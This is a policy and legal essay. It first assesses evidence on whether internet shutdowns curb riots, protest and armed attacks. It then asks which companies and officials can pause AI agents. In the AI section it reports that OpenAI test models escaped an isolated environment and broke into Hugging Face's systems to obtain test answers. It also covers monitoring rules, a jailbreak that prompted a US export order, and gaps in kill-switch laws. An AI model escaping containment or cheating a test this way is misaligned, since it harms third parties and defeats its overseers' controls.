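Comparing the same place before and after a shutdown has the opposite fault of making the shutdown look more effective than it was. Officials often act when unrest is at its height, and it usually subsides from there anyway, so they can credit the shutdown with a calm that would have come without it. Political targeting may also distort the comparison. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that Indian shutdowns fit a pattern of targeting political opponents. If officials cut the network around opposition rallies that were never likely to turn violent, the shutdowns will appear to have prevented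 violence.

Good evidence would compare people who lost service with people in the same danger who kept it. It would measure the harm cited in the order, such as mob killings, rather than the number of marches. It would also cover neighbouring areas and the days after service returned, to show whether the shutdown prevented violence or only moved or delayed it. Evidence for the necessity test would have to compare the shutdown with a milder measure, such as blocking one app, and none of the studies below does that.

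### Riots in India

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) was an early attempt to measure how shutdowns affect protest. As Rydzak explained in an article for ThePrint, he combined daily records of thousands of protests across India in 2016 with the place, timing and length of each shutdown. During a shutdown, each successive day of protest brought more violence than was typical when the internet stayed on. The results for peaceful protest were inconsistent. Rydzak's explanation is that a riot needs much less coordination than a peaceful march, so people who cannot coordinate switch to violence.

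His data fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that officials correctly guessed which protests would get worse. He had only one year of data and no comparison group that faced the same unrest with working phones.

Schiller (2024) found such a group in *Disconnecting Dissent*, a preliminary paper whose results may change. Indian authorities usually cut off whole districts, but some rural masts reach up to 70 kilometres, so people near a district's edge may still pick up a signal from a neighbouring district where the network is on. Schiller looked for subdistricts inside the shutdown area with such a signal across at least half their territory, and compared them with adjoining subdistricts without that coverage. Both groups experienced the same unrest and were under the same shutdown order. He could use 214 of more than 500 shutdowns between 2012 and 2022, which gave him 102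 subdistricts with a stray signal and 128 without. He left out Jammu and Kashmir, where long and overlapping restrictions made the data hard to interpret.

In the week after a shutdown began, riots fell by about 0.46 per subdistrict where the signal remained, but by only about 0.21 where it was lost. Schiller attributes the difference, about 0.25 riots per subdistrict, to the shutdown. An official who looked only at the disconnected subdistricts would see riots decline and conclude that the shutdown had worked. Schiller found no detectable effect on peaceful protests.

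This result warrants caution. A distant mast may cover half a subdistrict on a map yet give most people there no usable connection. The places are mostly rural, so the result may not apply to central Delhi. Schiller reports no significant difference between the groups in anything he checked, but his figures show that the places that kept a signal averaged 636,000 people against 465,000, a gap that is significant at the loosest of the usual thresholds. More populous places may have had more room for riots to fall, although the two groups had similar numbers of riots beforehand. When he allows for the same subdistrict appearing several times, the main result becomes only marginally significant.

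The study is therefore weak evidence that shutdowns cause riots. It is stronger evidence that they don't prevent many, because a large reduction is unlikely even under its most cautious calculation.

### Protests that carried on

Research on other countries mostly concerns protest, which governments often equate with disorder. In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) plotted daily counts of demonstrations and riots before, during and after shutdowns in African countries between January 2017 and May 2019. They saw no strong effect in either direction. Where protest had already built up, it generally continued or spiked. In Ethiopia, the two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations were 29 November 2017, before a block on social media, and 19 December, during it.

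Sudan's 68-day block on social media shows that a shutdown can disrupt social media use without ending a protest movement. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from an average of 56% to under 10%. Protests against President Omar al-Bashir continued, partly because an association of 17 professional unions could organise them, and the army removed him in April 2019. Rydzak and his co-authors did not claim to establish a statistical link. They chose countries where people were already protesting, and nobody can say how large the crowds would have been with Facebook available.

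In the best-known case, Hosni Mubarak's government cut Egypt's internet and mobile networks early on 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, compared that day with 25 January, the first day of protest, partly using emails that organisers had sent beforehand. Protest in Cairo had been concentrated around Tahrir Square, but on the 28th it broke out across the city. By 6 p.m. the police were overwhelmed and the government had called in the army. Hassanpour argues that the cut encouraged this spread.

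His explanation uses a threshold model, which Slee (2011) describes in notes on an early version of the work. Each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined, and a few people protest whatever others do. For example, a woman in Cairo might join when a third of the people she hears from are protesting. Online she follows 300 people, of whom 30 are protesting, so she stays at home. Once the network is down, she hears only from six neighbours. Two of them are protesting, so she joins them. But if none of the six had joined, losing the network would have kept her at home. The model shows how a shutdown could spread protest, but it can also predict that a shutdown would limit it.

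A more basic problem with comparing the two days is that 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had called for mass protests after noon prayers. Crowds might have filled the city even if every phone had been working. Because the comparison covers only one shutdown in one country, it cannot separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the call to protest after Friday prayers.

The main evidence that shutdowns can achieve their aims comes from Myanmar. Six weeks after the coup of February 2021, the army ordered operators to block all mobile data. *Technology of Liberation or Control?* compared protest and violence before and after the block in areas with different levels of mobile access, according to a World Bank blog post about the study. Losing access reduced demonstrations in the following months, but not other forms of political conflict. The effect on demonstrations later disappeared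 as the authorities restricted what people could do online. Areas with good access may also have differed in other ways, for instance if soldiers concentrated on the towns.

The block in Myanmar reduced activity that human rights law protects but did not reduce violence. This makes it an awkward precedent for a government lawyer trying to show that shutdowns work. In a democracy, a court should ask whether the order was meant to stop assaults or assemblies, since a shutdown's effect on one is little evidence of its effect on the other.

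Protesters also adapt to shutdowns. Open Magazine's *CJP Protests* describes how students at the 2026 protest site in Delhi, with help from sympathetic technologists, tried systems that worked without the mobile network. So a shutdown that disrupts organisers in the first week may mostly affect shopkeepers and residents by the third.

### Phones and armed attacks

In a war, a shutdown may help the side that orders it without making anyone safer. Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages. Her data ran from March 2011 to September 2013, according to EFF. Killings rose just before and during the outages, and rose most where government forces were fighting armed opponents. Gohdes also estimated the number of unrecorded deaths to test whether the government cut the network to hide atrocities, and found no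 support for this. She concluded that the blackouts were part of military operations, meant to stop opposition groups from coordinating.

Killings rose before the network failed, so the outages cannot have caused all of the increase. The government also may not have caused every outage. In *Civil War and Contagion in Small Worlds* (2017), Hassanpour repeats Edward Snowden's claim that American intelligence accidentally disabled a central router in 2012, causing the longest countrywide outage of the conflict. If so, the timing of at least one blackout was unrelated to the government's plans. An accidental outage would help researchers by avoiding the selection problem, but it would weaken the case for treating every outage as strategy.

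According to the Hertie School's summary of her later research, Syrian state violence was more targeted where people had internet access and more indiscriminate where they did not. An army that disconnects an area can lose its own source of information about who is there.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, reached a similar conclusion by studying what happened when people in Iraq gained mobile service rather than lost it. They matched the opening dates of 2,416 mobile masts with about 169,000 recorded insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009. Their best comparison was between masts that brought a signal to places that had none and masts that only added capacity where phones already worked. If violence had fallen merely because companies built in places that were calming down, it should have fallen around both kinds. It fell only around masts that brought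 substantial new coverage, by about 40% of the average level there.

They think the main reason is that civilians could now report insurgents safely by phoning from home, whereas visiting an army post might get them killed. Roadside bombings also fell, even though mobile phones had given insurgents new ways to set off the bombs.

A new mast changes people's habits over months, while a shutdown may last an afternoon, so switching off a network would not necessarily raise violence by 40%. The study covered phone calls and texts, which makes it stronger evidence against total blackouts than against cuts to mobile data that leave calls working. The result also depended on an army that could act on tips. Earlier research on Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach associated new coverage with a rise of 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an area's yearly chance of a conflict event. Shapiro and Weidmann suspect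 that part of this increase came from better reporting, because people with phones can tell journalists about attacks. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* compared places in Afghanistan just inside and just outside signal range, and found that the chance of any attack was 2 percentage points lower with coverage.

### The security case at its best

Defenders of shutdowns can accept all this and still make a good argument that some orders work. The studies average over many orders, including careless ones. If most of those shutdowns achieved nothing, the average could fail to show that one of them prevented a massacre. The strongest case for a shutdown is a short, local order against a known danger, where police need a few hours and have no other way to get them.

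The kidnapping rumour in the invented town fits that description. Such a rumour can reach thousands of phones before an officer reaches the first victim, and a later correction will not disperse a crowd that has already killed someone. Slowing the messages until patrols arrive could save lives even if the rumour keeps circulating. Shah (2021) notes in *(Dis)information Blackouts* that governments justify blackouts as a way to counter misinformation. But a shutdown also stops people from checking the story online or sending for help through an app, and the rumour can still spread by telephone call. The useful evidence would be a record of how fast the messages were spreading, where the crowds were and how long the police needed to arrive, most of which officials could collect on the night.

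Attackers use phones to coordinate. Shapiro and Weidmann report that Iraqi insurgents attacked water and electricity but spared mobile networks, and threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. The Taliban, by contrast, forced operators to switch off their masts at night so that villagers could not inform on them. The effect of a shutdown therefore depends on whether the attackers or the police rely on the network more, and an official should have to establish which it is in the particular place.

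A shutdown meant to prevent a remote detonation could set off the bomb, even though this looks like the clearest case for a shutdown. Some insurgents in Iraq built bombs to explode when jamming cut off a call. The earlier example of a bomb in a station assumed that cutting the signal would make people safer, but police need some evidence about the device, as well as about the bomber, before they cut the network around it. This risk does not defeat the argument for an emergency power, but it is a reason for even the most urgent order to record what officials knew.

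### Exams as a test

Exam shutdowns avoid most of these difficulties. The authorities know the exam date months ahead, the shutdown lasts a few hours, and the aim is to stop cheating, which schools have used other methods against for generations. Schiller names Gujarat and Rajasthan among the Indian states that have justified shutdowns as a way to stop exam cheating.

Indian states generally cut mobile data during exams to stop anyone from photographing the questions and receiving answers from outside. Iraq has usually cut service across the country for a few hours early on exam mornings to stop leaked papers from circulating before the exam starts. Neither method prevents the kind of cheating that the other targets, or older forms of cheating.

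| Kind of cheating | Cut during the exam | Cut before the exam | Milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate sends questions out and gets answers by app | Stops it on mobile data | No effect | Search for phones at the door |
| Paper leaks that morning, during delivery | Too late if it has spread | Slows it online | Deliver papers later, under seal |
| Someone sells the paper days earlier | No effect | No effect, unless buyers wait until that morning | Several versions of the paper |
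| Another person sits the exam | No effect | No effect | Identity checks |
| Invigilator gives out answers | No effect | No effect | Outside invigilators |

If calls and texts still work, a smuggled phone can also receive a list of multiple-choice answers without mobile data. Searching candidates would stop that as well, so this milder measure may be more effective than a shutdown against cheating inside the hall. If so, the shutdown would fail even the strict German version of the necessity test. The state's best reply is that invigilators take bribes, and a network cut does not depend on their honesty. That is a fair point about the first row of the table, but it does not address exam papers sold the week before.

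A government that shuts down networks during exams every year has had time to test whether this stops candidates from sharing answers, and it could do so using the answer sheets it keeps. Candidates who share answers tend to make the same mistakes. If shutdowns work, suspicious clusters of identical wrong answers should be rarer at centres under a shutdown than at comparable centres without one.

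Indian judges have been firmer with shutdowns ordered for exams than with those ordered for security. The Calcutta High Court stayed the West Bengal order mentioned earlier in March 2022, while the school exams were still under way, so its ruling restored service on days when the order would have cut it. Few shutdown rulings have done this. The order's aim was also a problem, because neither the Telegraph Act nor the UN covenant lists preventing cheating among its permitted purposes.

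In Jharkhand, the government cut mobile data on 21 and 22 September 2024 for a recruitment exam for state jobs. The High Court declined to intervene on the first day. On the second, a Sunday, the state extended the cut to fixed broadband, and the judges held a special sitting. They ordered the government to restore service and not to suspend the internet for any exam without the court's permission while the case was pending. The judges were angry that the state had gone further than it had told them it would, which probably mattered more than any evidence about cheating. Still, the court was right to require permission, because an exam timetable leaves ample time to ask a judge first.

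By then, SFLC had asked the Supreme Court to address exam shutdowns nationally. In September 2022 the Court asked the information technology ministry whether it had a protocol for them. The petition was still pending when Jharkhand cut its network two years later, so states had no national ruling to follow.

### What courts have asked for

Courts have asked for evidence of danger more often than for evidence that a shutdown would reduce it. The ECOWAS Court, for example, demanded that Senegal analyse the risk. India's Supreme Court accepted unseen security material in Anuradha Bhasin and required no records of how well the 2017 block on social media had worked. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo wrote in 2020 that no government had presented evidence that any shutdown was necessary. They could assess only public evidence, but a government with good results would have had a strong reason to publish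 them.

Challengers have begun to supply research themselves. The *Complete Petition in Chongtham Victor Singh Anr Vs State of Manipur* (2023), filed against the long shutdown in Manipur, annexed a 54-page paper dated 7 February 2019. The date and length match Rydzak's study of India. Filing the paper was sensible, but a judge could fairly object that a correlation from 2016 does not show what would happen in Manipur in 2023.

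The research can still affect how much a government has to explain when it repeats a shutdown. A first, brief shutdown will usually pass the suitability test, because it is reasonable to assume that people who cannot send messages will not spread a rumour. That assumption is harder to defend by the tenth order. The German court's limit on how long an untested forecast can justify a measure suits repeated shutdowns well. A judge applying it would ask the home secretary for the number of attacks before and after each earlier shutdown, and for the same figures from neighbouring districts that stayed online, all of which the police already have on record.

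## Who can order AI agents to stop today?

The companies that run AI agents can stop most of them quickly, but public officials have few clear powers to order them to do so. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools, for example to edit code, send messages or make payments. In June 2026 the American government used export control law to force a developer to withdraw two models worldwide. The European Union can make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but the procedure is slow. Neither legal system clearly lets an official stop all the agents running in an area, the way an Indian home secretary can shut off an area's mobile data.

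### What there is to switch off

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the task and a record of the agent's work so far to an AI model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. The model returns the next action, and the program carries it out with a tool and a credential, such as a password or access key, then sends back the result. The shared services that agents use (model hosting, tools, networks, identity, messaging and payments) are called agent infrastructure. Anyone who controls one of these services can interrupt the loop, and a pause order is a binding instruction to do so for a limited time.

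| What stops | Who holds the switch | What escapes the pause |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's credentials | The service that issued them, or the customer's administrator | The agent itself, which may have other logins |
| One customer's account | The model provider | The customer's agents on other providers' models |
| One model version | Its developer and any cloud company that hosts it | Agents that change to another model; downloaded copies |
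| Tools and network access | Whoever runs the machines on which the agent acts | The model, which can still answer questions |
| A whole provider | The provider | Agents on rival models; downloaded copies |
| A shared cloud | The cloud company | Agents on other clouds and private machines |

Narrow measures, such as cancelling one credential, do little collateral harm, much like disabling the single phone number connected to a bomb. Shutting down a shared cloud is closer to a total network blackout, because shops, hospitals and government offices on the same servers would also lose service.

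A pause of one model version is easy to get round, because a customer can often switch the same program to another model. No provider can pause downloaded copies, which matters to defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and its staff used their own open-source models to investigate.

### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

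The agents in that attack belonged to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The company was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped from an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's account of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own infrastructure when OpenAI's staff made contact. Hugging Face needed no legal order, because a company can shut intruders out of its own computers.

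OpenAI then paused every research-cluster run in which a frontier model (one of its most advanced) could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. OpenAI imposed stricter measures on one research prototype that had taken part in the attack. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, with no announced end date.

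OpenAI's second pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The pause lasted two weeks for the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and longer for its largest planned run. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The public learned of the pause from an announcement on 18 August.

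OpenAI had the authority to do all this only because it owned the systems. No law required it to consider milder measures, publish its decision or let an outsider review it. It briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the company, much as India's Review Committees are part of the government that orders a shutdown. Even so, the pause had some features that courts have looked for in shutdown orders. OpenAI separated the runs with internet access from the rest and resumed work as it became safe, giving priority to safety research.

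OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for future emergencies. Automated monitors watch training and testing that involve tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the agent to keep running. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where a mistaken pause delays an experiment, but it would be harsh for a hospital that relied on the agent.

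OpenAI ordered a narrower stop for a model built to work alone for very long periods. A few staff had monitored access to the model and saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

Some of the summer's restrictions had a condition for ending but no date. On 18 August a significant number of research workloads were still paused, and OpenAI said they would stay paused until it had moved them to environments that met its new security standard. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company also required monitoring whenever that model ran with tools, not only in training and tests. Monitoring is milder than a pause because the agent can keep working, but OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20% to the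 computing power used by the work it covered.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordering it not to give either version to any foreign national without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

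The order took effect at once. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This stopped agents as well as chatbots, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was among the products that lost Fable 5. Customers could have kept an agent working on one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

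Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg obtained, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and required a licence "until further notice". France's Conseil d'État had annulled the TikTok block in New Caledonia largely because it too had no end date.

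The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both his account and the company's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials did make these requests, they tried a milder measure before sending the letter.

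Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that it exposed only minor flaws, and later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order achieved little, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result.

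Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested the company's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The safeguards could be strong and still have one dangerous gap, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the evaluation.

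### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, starting with its own products. It dealt separately with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offered the model.

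By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. A narrower order might have required such a filter, or suspended only the cybersecurity functions, without affecting translators and accountants. The filter took time to build, so a brief full stop may have been necessary on the first night, but the case for a full stop weakened each day.

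The conditions for lifting the order went beyond that one flaw. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the commitments Lutnick cited included working with the government on release plans for future models as well as current ones. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. An official who can stop a product without giving reasons can use that power to bargain over other matters.

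No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. SFLC's petition against the Delhi shutdowns had ended the same way.

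Four House members, two from each party, had also put 12 questions to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the order and who would decide. A well-drafted order would have answered most of these questions.

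### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department can send them without the public consultation that a general rule requires, and that it does not publish them. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, requires every shutdown order to be public.

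Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Lutnick's order doubtful. He relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order covered foreigners from every country. He also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable users receive answers to their requests but never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously held that potential access is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

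The government could plausibly argue that access might give away the technology gradually, because a foreign rival could send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. It could also argue that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. The second argument is better, but it would justify controlling dangerous answers, whereas the letter covered two entire models. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

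Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that they believe it requires. Kessler answered only part of this, saying that "is informed" letters need no formal approval from other departments. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the whole system, excludes most ordinary court review of the department's decisions, so a challenger would have to argue that Lutnick exceeded his powers or breached the constitution.

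Even if the order was lawful, it is a poor model for a general power to stop agents. It applied only to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. If Anthropic learns to verify nationality, a similar order would leave American customers' agents running.

### Powers written for other purposes

The other laws that an official might use differ most in whether they reach agents that are already running.

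| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Reach over running agents | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Breach of a provider's duties, or a systemic risk | European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 51(3) | Persistent breach causing serious harm and involving a crime that threatens life or safety | National judge, at a regulator's request | Blocks users' access to an online intermediary | A judge, beforehand |
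| US Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | President | Might disconnect a data centre | No special procedure |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | President | Only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Courts, afterwards |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Developer | All copies that the developer controls | Attorney General could sue |

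Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check its provider's compliance when documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

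The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can ask for measures that reduce a risk. Oddly, the harsher power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition and applies wherever "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not specify how strictly to read "necessary", so the German and Canadian versions of the test could lead to different results here as well.

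Article 93 is mainly a power over market access. A provider that withdraws a hosted model can stop the agents that depend on it, but cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Under the Act, recalling a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, can mean disabling its use. National authorities can order such a recall under Article 79 if a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This is probably the closest European law comes to an order to switch off a running agent. But each order covers only one product, and authorities can give the company up to 15 working days to comply.

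The AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of them was a prototype the company never intended to release. The Commission would have struggled to order that test to stop, at least for the prototype.

Article 51(3) of the Digital Services Act has the most careful safeguards of the five. The regulator must first exhaust its other powers and demand an action plan from the company's management. Before asking a judge for an order, it must normally give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The order must be proportionate and must not unduly restrict access to lawful information. It lasts four weeks, and the judge must cap the number of extensions.

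But the article is better suited to a website that refuses to comply than to a runaway agent. Two weeks is far too long if an agent is attacking a hospital. The article also covers only intermediaries, which carry or store other people's information. A cloud company that hosts agents is an intermediary, but a model that generates its own answers does not fit the definition easily.

### American emergency powers

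Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency or a state of public peril, but the president can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war.

The distinction matters because data centres connect mainly by fibre-optic cable, which would fall under the stricter wire power. A president who closed a data centre's cable links during a war would cut off its agents, and everything else on its servers, from the outside world. Whether the computers themselves are facilities for communication by wire is far less certain, and no court has decided the question. An attack like July's, by an American company's agents in peacetime, would not meet the condition for using the wire power.

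The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a lower threshold but is aimed at foreign threats. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. The president can then control transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. Russia sanctions under the Act already cover some cloud services, so it might support an order to stop serving a foreign group's agents. However, the Act bars controls on "informational materials", and a company would argue that a model's answers qualify. The Act gives no clear basis for stopping an American customer's agent that runs on an American model.

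### What the states kept

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed, was the only one of these texts that dealt directly with shutting down AI. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop a customer's work.

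The bill also told developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This protection against collateral harm was weak, because a developer could consider a hospital's needs and still switch off its agents. The Indian Supreme Court's direction to consider essential services had the same limit. The bill also gave no official the power to shut a model down directly. It required developers to write down when they would shut a model down, and the Attorney General could go to court if a developer broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

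Later state laws kept the documentation and reporting requirements but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Neither law lets the state order a developer to shut a model down. California's law on interrupting phone service is no substitute, because it covers only services that must provide access to emergency calls.

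### Agents that no single order would reach

In a hypothetical case, 9,000 copies of one agent are emptying bank accounts with stolen passwords. A third use a model hosted by an American provider, a third run a downloaded model on a rented cloud, and a third run it on private computers in a dozen countries. The provider can close the customer accounts behind the first group, although whoever runs the agents may switch to another model. The cloud company can cut off the second group if it can identify them, but no single party can shut down all the copies on private computers.

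Police could obtain warrants for particular servers in their own country, but none of the laws above would let one official stop all 9,000 copies. The banks could do more than the police or any official by cancelling the stolen passwords. This would end the thefts without stopping any agents, and honest customers would lose only a little time. An official who ordered the whole cloud to shut down would do far more harm and still leave two-thirds of the copies running.

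The most important gap is in American federal law, because so many of the leading developers are in the United States. No federal statute clearly lets an official order a provider to stop serving agents to Americans, or a developer to halt training or an internal test. A June 2026 executive order asks developers only to share powerful models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate, but those tools are the export controls whose legal basis is in doubt.

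Anthropic has asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a procedure if officials are going to switch models on and off. A national law would leave foreign developers' agents running. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was time to start building tools to coordinate slowdowns across companies and countries.

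## Should a pause of AI agents be judged as a limit on rights or as a safety order?

The choice of test should depend mainly on who loses service. The law on unsafe products is a good enough guide when an official stops one faulty agent. Under that approach, the official can act on reasonable evidence and give the company a prompt hearing afterwards. But if the order stops a service that thousands of blameless people use to write, work or get medical care, it resembles a network shutdown, and the state should prove necessity beforehand unless the danger leaves no time. Courts have not settled which standard governs AI agents, but American and European judges have often ruled on when officials may stop something dangerous first and justify it later.

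### A pause as a limit on rights

If an official pauses an AI model, people who did nothing dangerous can lose the use of their agents. They might include a journalist who has an agent search thousands of court records, a shopkeeper who has one answer orders overnight, and a man who cannot type and has one fill in his benefit forms. The rulings from India and Senegal that protected online trade and work would support their complaint.

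On this view, proof has to come before the order because a later hearing usually comes too late to help. This happened in most of the shutdown cases and in the one known lawsuit over the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

Officials can also use safety as a pretext. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. In March a federal judge found the company likely to succeed on its claims that the government had retaliated against its speech and denied it due process, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). She also thought the designation looked pretextual. Her findings were preliminary and concerned a different measure. But when the Commerce Department issued its June order without public reasons, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out again, as Just Security noted. Requiring the government to prove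 the danger before it issued the order would have tested that suspicion.

Even a safety regulator can lose in court if its order is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the ban as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An official who paused every company's agents because one company's agents had misbehaved would likewise be assuming that all of them were as dangerous.

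But the drillers gained little from their victory. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the first ban. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### A pause as a safety order

The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It was the last of the main regulators to act, after China on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March. Passengers missed journeys and airlines lost money, but few people would have wanted the regulator to prove necessity to a judge while the aircraft kept flying.

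Defenders of the safety approach see an agent as more like an aircraft than a newspaper, because it moves money and changes files, and a fault in one version is present in every copy. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes a related argument on the government's behalf, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has the mix of civilian and hostile uses they exist to govern.

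The best argument for judging a pause as a safety order is speed. Hugging Face stopped the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026 without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test only four days later. If the law had required someone to identify the responsible company and prove a case against it before a pause, the hearing would have come after the attack had ended.

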